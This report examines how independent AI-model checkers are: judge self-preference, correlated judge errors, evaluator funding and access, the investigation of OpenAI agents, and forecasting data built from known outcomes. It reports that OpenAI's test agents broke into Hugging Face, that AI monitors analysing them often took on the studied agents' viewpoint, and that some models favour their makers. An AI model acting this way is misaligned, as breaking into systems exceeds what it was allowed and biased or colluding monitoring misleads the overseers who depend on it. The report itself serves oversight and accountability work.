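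All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two OpenAI models had the strongest self-preference, and Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks. Removing the grading criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26, and showing who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09. Hiding who wrote an answer is therefore a weak safeguard, and the models may be responding to a familiar style. The comparison with doctors' opinions was still incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether an answer's own model or the other judges came closer to the truth.

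Judges can be biased for or against their own answers. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Finke and Casper found no favouritism among their judges, but those judges were rating how positive an answer sounded and were not told who had written it. Teams building a checker should therefore measure the bias of the judge they use and find out how it was chosen. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found that AI agents asked to design an evaluation system tend to choose their own company's model as judge, so a team that lets a coding agent build its checker may get that company's model by default.

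The obvious remedy is a panel of models from several companies. It helps less than one might expect, because the models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in cases with a known answer. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is:

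effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. When all three agree, the ministry has much less confirmation than three independent votes would provide.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's own models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same company shared more errors, so it is unclear how much mixing companies helps. Mixing strong and weak models helps more. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. It also made the majority vote more accurate on a set of safety questions (71% against 67%) and slightly more accurate on a general set (91.5% against 90%). But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did best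 on the general set, with 93%.

The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a checker that relies entirely on AI judges will become less independent with each generation, even if no company owns or pays it. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share. These shared mistakes are a reason to prefer an outside checker with its own verified answers over one that only sends the same question to several models.

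### Where independence matters to users

Independence matters most when the developer gains from one answer and the user cannot easily check it. Three kinds of work fit this description.

Independence matters most clearly when judging a developer's own claims. xAI describes Grok as an attempt to build a "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" system. Finke and Casper found that xAI's models were more lenient toward their maker than any other company's models were toward theirs. A customer could not have learned this from xAI's website.

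Independence also matters for politically contested facts. Researchers at Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and concluded that people should not use them for political advice, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Companies can also change a model's leanings at any time, though of the seven chatbots in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, only Grok had changed noticeably along with politics in Washington. On such questions, it is not enough for a checker to be independent of the developers, because a conservative may distrust a university as much as OpenAI. Finnveden proposed having several technically competent institutions with different political affiliations, so that each side trusts at least one.

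The third case is advice on regulating developers. Finke and Casper showed DeepSeek's V4 Pro model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, on the grounds that the article reported an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor. The researchers picked this reply because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, and its argument is reasonable. But a legislator cannot tell whether the model would have argued the same way about another company.

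Independence from model developers matters little for much everyday research. A scientist who wants the original report of a vaccine trial can open the link to check that it is the right paper. An aide who asks Gemini to summarise a hearing on milk prices can compare the summary with the transcript, and Google gains nothing from a slanted version. These users will choose the most convenient tool, so an independent one has to be better or cheaper to attract them.

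The same task can move from one group to the other. If the witness at the hearing is Google's chief executive, the aide has a reason to want a different summariser. Betley and colleagues also asked models for research on whether having an interesting job matters, for a user deciding whether to leave their job for a duller but better-paid one. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the user already worked there.

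### Independence and access

Outsiders see less than insiders, which limits what they can find. Finke and Casper established that some models favour their makers, but not why. The companies might have intended it or caused it by accident, perhaps by training on their employees' writing, or the tendency might have developed without anyone causing it directly. Finke and Casper could only invite the companies to investigate. Outsiders may also see a flattering version of a model. For most closed models, Betley and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning. When they examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning on one task, acknowledgements of bias were less frequent than in the summaries.

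The four possible homes Todd listed for a project fall at different points along his trade-off between independence on one side and access and money on the other. A research group inside an AI company would have the best access but would fail the ownership test. A hedge fund or consultancy would have money, but its clients' interests might conflict with publication. A non-profit working on policy could pass all five tests but might be short of money and access to models. Finnveden saw advantages in working inside the companies, because a team there could use unreleased models and plan around them, and because outsiders might one day be unable to keep up.

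How much access a project needs depends on its question. Researchers can measure how a released model treats its developer with only an ordinary account, but they need the developer's permission to learn whether an unreleased model is safe. Some policy work needs neither. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute of about fourteen scholars, costing roughly $12 million a year, to study the actors, incentives and institutions involved in governing AI. The institute would work without access to proprietary models or training data. A team can therefore choose its question first and ask a developer only for the access that question requires.

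Forethought would ideally want organisations with both plenty of resources and incentives that match the public good. Few have both, so its advice that poorer organisations concentrate on public evaluation is a compromise. Such evaluation is cheap. Finke and Casper's study, for example, took two researchers and models that anyone can rent. Public evaluation also gives larger companies a reason to improve their tools, and it guards against an early, mediocre tool gaining people's trust and keeping it by recommending itself over its rivals.

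Public evaluation changes a company's behaviour only if customers or journalists read the results, and the results go out of date quickly. Finke and Casper tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the developers of both have since released newer models. An evaluator therefore needs steady funding, rather than a single grant, to keep repeating its tests.

### Competitors as checkers, and who pays

Developers could check one another. OpenAI has no reason to protect xAI, and a user who puts the same question to three companies' models may notice a bias that only one model has. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers doing politically sensitive work to use AI systems from more than one company, or to use none.

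This works poorly when the companies' models lean the same way. In the Post's test, even Grok and other models marketed as conservative cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. It also fails when every developer gains from the same answer, as they might on whether they should be legally liable for their models' mistakes. A competitor also has a motive to find fault. An accusation from OpenAI against DeepSeek may be true, but a government would want someone else to confirm it.

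Users may want independence and still not pay for it. Suppose checking the models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal cost $400,000 a year, or 20 cents for each of two million users. Few would subscribe, because a user benefits just as much from a report that someone else has paid for. The Pentagon could pay on behalf of all users, but its officials might not want evidence that they had bought the wrong model.

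The best paying customers are probably organisations that bear the loss when a model is wrong, such as a hospital that is responsible for its doctors' decisions. A team can test this by asking potential customers for a signed order instead of their opinion on whether independence matters. If the people who most need the answer are voters or patients, a charity or public body will have to pay. The funding test then applies to the donor too, since its wealth may come from shares in an AI company.

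## How independent checkers have kept or lost their independence

Organisations that check AI models fund their work in different ways. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for catastrophic risks, charges the companies a market price. Epoch AI, a non-profit that publishes data on AI progress, takes both grants and commissions. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models, releases them as open-source software. All four have had to protect at least some of the five kinds of independence (ownership, funding, access, the checker's own model and freedom to publish). Promptfoo, a testing startup, has agreed to give up its independent ownership.

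### Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI

Promptfoo began in 2024 as free software for testing prompts and models, and later sold companies a platform for finding weaknesses such as data leaks. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to buy the company for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI claimed that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies) trusted Promptfoo's tools.

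Many customers use such tools on models from OpenAI's rivals. Promptfoo promised to keep its open-source tools working with any AI model. OpenAI also said it would continue the open-source project and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work alongside staff.

Even if OpenAI keeps every promise, a customer who uses Promptfoo to compare GPT with Claude will rely on OpenAI's software, though anyone can copy the open-source code and keep developing it. This reliance matters little to an engineer who writes the test cases and reads the answers, but more to a buyer who accepts the tool's built-in tests and scores. That buyer can check how soon the tool supports new Claude and Gemini models compared with new GPT models, and which company's model grades the answers by default.

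Promptfoo had venture capital investors, who normally expect to sell their shares, and a developer is an obvious buyer for a testing company. METR, Epoch AI and Transluce have no shares to sell, though a developer can still hire their staff.

### Who pays the others

METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from those developers, which it needs for its tests.

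Refusing fees makes it harder to hire. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that its staff must follow frontier safety research closely, so it competes for them with the companies it assesses. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Partly because of this closeness, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

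The ties are a real weakness, but METR has still published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size, wording and interpretation of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence (METR, 2026).

Apollo works more like an accountancy firm. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it does not accept pay that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules remove the crudest pressures, but a client who dislikes one report can still decline to order another.

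According to its published list, Epoch AI has received about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch could therefore lose every commission from a developer and still pay its staff, but it would struggle if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

Transluce's founders argued in their founding letter that outsiders should be able to inspect and use the tools for checking AI models. Transluce later wrote in an appeal for donations that developers had used its systems to align models such as Claude 4, and that governments had used them too. Since the tools are open, a critic can rerun a test without asking Transluce or the developer, even if Transluce's funding changes. A donor should still ask what developers pay Transluce and on what terms.

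The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits of frontier developers, made a different choice from METR about taking money from AI company employees. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch in January. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from people who work at AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may want that, but many employees also hold shares in the company that an audit would embarrass.

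### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI lost some of its independence over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it, when other models scored below 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. One of Epoch's contractors complained publicly that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

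The contract also gave OpenAI an advantage in the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back for independent testing. But Epoch was still developing that set when OpenAI published its score. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

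Epoch protected its findings by keeping the right to test any model and publish the results. But it agreed not to tell people who was paying, which they needed to know to judge the findings.

Epoch then promised to give contributors clearer information about funding, data access and intended uses. It now lists its larger funders and clients and has committed to disclosing any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works for developers, and in 2026 OpenAI hired it to audit FrontierMath's data and to build a verifier for a new set of unsolved problems.

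Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers allow for it, but a checker can acquire a conflict without making any new decision. Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. In November 2026 Anthropic was planning to list its shares, so a checker that holds a fund tracking the sector could become a part-owner of a company it evaluates.

### What METR could see and say at Anthropic

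METR's recent public work has depended on what developers let it see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for its first report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside those companies. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

Under that arrangement, a company can still remove most of the evidence. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses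 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

The reason is plausible, and METR could share its main conclusions freely. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one and have to trust its judgement. METR's funding and social ties therefore matter more than they would if it could publish the evidence. METR did protect readers somewhat by keeping the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

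### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI.

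The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They revised the report substantially both times, so a two-day visit would have produced a much weaker account.

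OpenAI gave the checkers about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the activity.

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could have missed agents that behaved differently. It later supplied a broader set. To check that set for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the set for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any checker that depends on a company's selection of records can use the same test.

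OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the agreement's scope and terms. The investigators disclosed that they changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. One marked redaction removes details of how the internal model was trained and used, which might help to explain its behaviour.

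The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not see the company's separate report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

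Wijk and colleagues were least independent in the model they used for the analysis. They could not read everything themselves, so they delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate deception, but could not rule it out. The work used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI supplied free. A small organisation that refuses fees could hardly have paid for this itself.

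### New demand for checkers

Since September 2026, developers have promised to admit outside checkers. In the White House accord, signed late that month, companies agreed to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside it with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same.

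| Promise | Legal force | Independence | Who pays | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies choose an "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Still open in October | Companies have begun to name evaluators |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Company's own pledge | No shares in the company and no dependence on it | METR takes no fee | Six METR staff have access |
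| OpenAI's assessors | Company's own pledge | Company chooses them | METR takes no fee; Apollo usually charges | Agreements with four organisations |

The definition in Anthropic's row comes from its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's six staff have company computers and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

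Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier, so it does not yet pass the test of freedom to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choices but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase, so it may still provide that access.

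Staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear the same outcome will tell evaluators less.

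State legislation could create steadier demand than these promises. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, an early version of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. The most important details for a checker are who chooses the auditor, who pays, and which ties disqualify one. If a developer can replace its auditor every year, the law guarantees work for auditors as a group, but each auditor has an incentive to please the developer.

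### Small organisations or large audit firms

Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Much of this work overlaps with what small evaluators do.

Large firms have an advantage in routine audits, which require many people to read many documents. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, noting that big banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A legal requirement for annual audits would favour firms that can supply such teams. Insurers and corporate customers who want a familiar name on the report might also prefer these firms.

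Small organisations have a better chance with questions that need rare expertise, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They may also be freer to publish bad news than a consultancy whose clients use Claude. But their position is fragile as long as developers choose the evaluators and can end their access.

The small number of customers also threatens auditors' independence. Suppose ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year. A small firm with three of them as clients would earn $3 million a year, and would lose a third of that if one left after a harsh report. A large firm would barely notice losing the audit fee, but it might care more about keeping that developer as a customer for other services.

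The promises of 2026 therefore create an opening for small specialists, but not yet a lasting one. Faculty can already provide a general audit, so a new organisation would add little by offering another. It would be more useful if it answered a narrow question that large firms can't, and published its methods so that the work survives if a developer withdraws.

### Terms to write down and signs that they are failing

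A new checker can settle many of these problems before it has a client. The figures in this table are suggestions.

| Kind of independence | Term for the charter or contract | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No sale to a company that the organisation has checked in the past five years; tests become public if it closes | Investors start looking for a buyer |
| Funding | No shares in checked companies, no pay that depends on results, and at most 20% of income from one developer | A client delays renewal until it has seen the draft report |
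| Access | A list of the records, models and interviews the checker will get, and 60 days' notice before access ends | The company sends summaries instead of records |
| The checker's own model | A second company's model, and people, repeat a sample of the work | Nobody has time to repeat the sample |
| Freedom to publish | Redactions only for listed reasons, and a 30-day limit on the company's review | Drafts return with requests to soften the tone |

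Above all, a contract should let the checker disclose from the first day that the contract exists, who pays for the work and what data the developer can see. Epoch AI lacked that right. If a developer refuses to allow this, the checker should decline the work, because it will not be able to explain the arrangement later.

METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. A contract can add a ban on retaliation against employees who speak to the checker in good faith. A checker could adapt the ban that FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, sets out for its own staff in *We are committed to transparency*.

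Developers who share confidential information will ask checkers to protect it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A checker that can show similar precautions has a stronger case against giving developers broad redaction rights, since fewer people could leak a secret.

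A checker can lose its independence gradually, so it should track how much of its key evidence reaches the public. Before sending each report to the company, it can list the ten pieces of evidence that matter most to its conclusions, and afterwards record how many the public can see. If the number falls from eight to three over a few reports, readers are getting more of the checker's opinion and less of its evidence, even if the company has never vetoed a finding. The checker should publish the count with each report and tell its funders before signing another contract on the same terms.

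## Collecting forecasting questions with known outcomes

Resolved-outcome data consist of questions about the future, the forecasts that people or models made, and what then happened. They are the clearest ground truth that an epistemic project can collect. Once an outcome such as an election result is public, anyone can use it to score earlier forecasts or to train a model to forecast better. Nobody can withdraw it, whereas a checker that studies a developer's unreleased models can lose its best evidence when the developer ends its access. However, the most common kind of resolved-outcome data has become easy to copy.

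### Why outcomes make an unusual training signal

Developers often train a model on ratings of its answers from people or another model, so it may learn to please its raters instead of being right. A forecast can be scored against the outcome, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If a model gives a 90% chance that a parliament will pass a budget by Friday and the vote fails, it scores badly however persuasive its reasoning was.

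Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that a model acting as judge sees only what the forecaster saw, so its own biases pass into the training. An outcome adds information that nobody had when the model made its forecast. Much advice to decision-makers cannot be checked against an outcome. For example, no later event settles whether a treaty was wise, so anyone training a model to write about that has to rely on readers' opinions.

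New outcomes also arrive every day. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites. Many are minor, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F on a given date.

An outcome gives a trainer less information than an answer key because it depends partly on chance. A forecaster who said 70% may have been right even if the event did not happen. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% has an expected Brier score 0.01 better than someone who says 60%. But the gap between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes roughly 340 such questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors.

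Outcomes are also scarcer for distant events. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expected enough data on events one to twelve months away to learn which kinds of reasoning work, but not enough to teach models the subtle habits that help them predict tomorrow's news. For events more than a year away, he expected no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked over shorter periods.

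### From a news story to a training example

The pipeline has seven steps:

1. Write questions. A language model reads a news article and drafts questions, each with a deadline and a source that will settle the answer.
2. Filter them. Another model removes questions that are vague, trivial or impossible to resolve.
3. Set a cutoff date. The forecaster may read only what was available by then.
4. Record the forecast, along with the searches and reasoning that led to it.
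5. Resolve the question. A separate model, which never sees the forecast, looks up what happened.
6. Score the forecast, for instance with the Brier score.
7. Train on the scores, so that reasoning that led to better forecasts becomes more likely.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on whether the Trump administration will announce an end to, or suspension of, its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The forecaster reads news published up to the 15 January cutoff, and the resolver reads news published after it.

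In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model write three questions about each of about 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and further checks left 52,183, or 7%. More than 40% of the questions selected partway through this process contained their own answer. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which only the leaked answers had been removed.

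AI agents can now resolve forecasting questions fairly reliably. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch describe agents that drafted 14,073 questions over six days in autumn 2025 and kept 1,499. In January 2026, three agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, decided when they disagreed. An expert who checked 100 answers by hand found four errors. The team estimated that about 4% of its questions were too flawed to count, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus.

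Some outcomes appear late. FutureWorld makes its forecasts at 8 p.m. and looks for the answers at 8:30 p.m. the next day. Over five days, it found no answer for about 36% of questions and discarded them. Discarding them wastes data and may favour events that websites report promptly.

The training step compares several forecasts of the same event. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, gives probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The squared errors, or Brier scores, are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.30. Training strengthens the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts, whose errors are below the mean, and weakens the rest. If the true chance was 60%, the 80% forecast was overconfident and got the biggest boost by luck. Over thousands of questions such luck averages out, and forecasts that match the true chance get the lowest average Brier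 score.

The choice of score still affects what a model learns. Chandak and colleagues had a model answer open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and state its confidence. When they trained it on a version of the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

### Forecasting the past

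Waiting for events is slow, so most teams ask models to forecast events that have already happened. This works only if neither the model's training nor its search tool has revealed the outcome.

Search engines' date filters do not keep later information out. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. The leaks came in four ways:

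- Websites had updated old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carried links to new ones. A 2016 article linked to a report of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages had false dates. One claimed that its last update was in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- An omission could give the answer away. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war implied that there had been none by 2024.

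They then tested a model on 93 questions whose answers the search had found. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the leaking pages, it was 0.108. That false gain of 0.134 is about twice the largest Brier gain from training reported below, so a careless backtest can make a useless method look excellent.

The fact that a question is being asked can also reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows in 2025 that the question has already resolved can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Questions written after the event are also biased toward things that happened, because news reports cover those more than things that didn't.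 One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have asked beforehand.

A frozen archive solves much of the search problem. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 18.8 million dated news articles and let models search only those published by the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues also held back everything from the last month before each question resolved. Finnveden noted that dating an article too early does more harm than dating it too late, because the first may reveal the answer while the second only deprives the forecaster of a source.

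It is harder to be sure what the model itself knows. Developers state cutoff dates to warn users that a model may not know about later events, but they don't guarantee that it knows nothing about them. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff or using only events after the model's release. Forethought would like developers to train models only on text from before a strict date, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on questions whose answers the model could not know. Finnveden suggested training a model on text in chronological order, which could produce versions whose knowledge ends at different dates. A developer would have to commit to either approach before starting an expensive training run, so a small team can't do this for a frontier model.

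### What training on outcomes has achieved

An earlier step came in 2024, when Halawi and colleagues had a model write several chains of reasoning for each question and used the outcomes to select those that had led to good forecasts. They then fine-tuned the model on the selected examples. The newer experiments put the score directly into training, as in the example of the four forecasts. Three of them used between 5,000 and 10,000 questions:

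| Experiment | Training questions | Model | Before | After | Untrained general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Qwen3-32B | Brier 0.247 | Brier 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *How Proper Scoring Rules* | 7,076 | gpt-oss-120b | Brier 0.186 | Brier 0.165 | None in the main comparison |
| Mantic | About 10,000 | gpt-oss-120b | 38.6 points | 45.8 points | Gemini 3 Pro: marginally lower |

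Mantic, a forecasting startup, reported its result in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines. The post uses a Metaculus score on which perfect forecasts earn 100 and always answering 50% earns 0.

In the first experiment, a trained model beat one about seven times its size on 293 Metaculus questions. But its score before training, 0.247, was hardly better than always answering 50%, and much of the gain came from better calibration.

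The second experiment started from a stronger model. In its test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting that probability would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat this by 0.018 and the trained one by 0.039. Training therefore improved the score by 0.021, which equals about sixteen months of general progress at the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 0.016 a year, although that estimate comes from different questions.

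Mantic's experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the scaffold. Without Mantic's research summaries and special tools, training raised the model's score by 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model still scored below the untrained one that had them. Questions with known outcomes are therefore not a substitute for good research. The trained model also made different errors from the frontier models, so the best mixture of forecasts gave it a weight of 40%. Mantic appears to have chosen the weights using the same questions it scored the mixture on, which would inflate the mixture's score.

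All three experiments involve companies with an interest in the result. Turtel and colleagues got their questions from the software of Lightning Rod Labs, where Turtel works. Academic teams have also found gains. Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters that had a better Brier score on their open-ended questions than gpt-oss-120b, which they had not trained, though it did worse than a few larger models on Metaculus questions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters whose forecasts were closer to market prices than those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, but closeness to market prices can't show whether the model would beat the market.

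None of the three experiments in the table trained a frontier model or repeated the training on successive generations of models. They show that training on outcomes can improve a forecaster, but leave its pass-through unknown. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers have not yet tested Chandak and colleagues' approach against experts in live tournaments.

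### Whether the data last

Questions about public events are largely an exception to the usual advice to build data because good data outlast any one model. Chandak and colleagues warn that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value when people adopt models trained on later text. For example, *Future-as-Label* trained on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025. News from 2025 contains many of the answers, so training a model on those questions after it has been trained on that news would reward recall instead of forecasting.

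A team can keep its pipeline and produce fresh questions, but other teams can do the same. Lightning Rod Labs claims in a blog post, *From Metric to Prediction*, that its software generated about 5,000 training examples on supply-chain disruption in a few hours. Prediction markets publish their outcomes, and Ye and colleagues have released 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket, along with the archive needed to replay them. Turtel and colleagues have also published their datasets, as have Chandak and colleagues. FutureWorld's team ran its whole daily loop on two graphics processors.

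Frontier developers have a reason to run the same pipeline even if they never sell forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on general knowledge and science questions, which could help a chatbot recognise when it doesn't know something. Finnveden's 2024 proposal to have AI systems write the questions has held up as a way to improve forecasting, but it gives a small team no lasting advantage.

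### The rebuild-in-a-month test

Before paying for a dataset, a chooser can ask whether a well-funded team could rebuild it in a month, and whether the copy would then be the same. A trial makes the answer less speculative:

1. Draw 100 records at random.
2. Give their topics and dates to two capable people who did not build the dataset, with a coding agent and a generous budget.
3. After a week, count how many questions, outcomes and original forecasts they have recovered.
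4. Run the same model on both versions and see whether the differences change its score or its ranking against other models.

Careful manual work alone does little to keep a question set from becoming redundant, because a rich company could easily pay for the same work. Bosse and colleagues found that resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, 5,000 questions would take about 1,080 hours, or a month's work for seven people.

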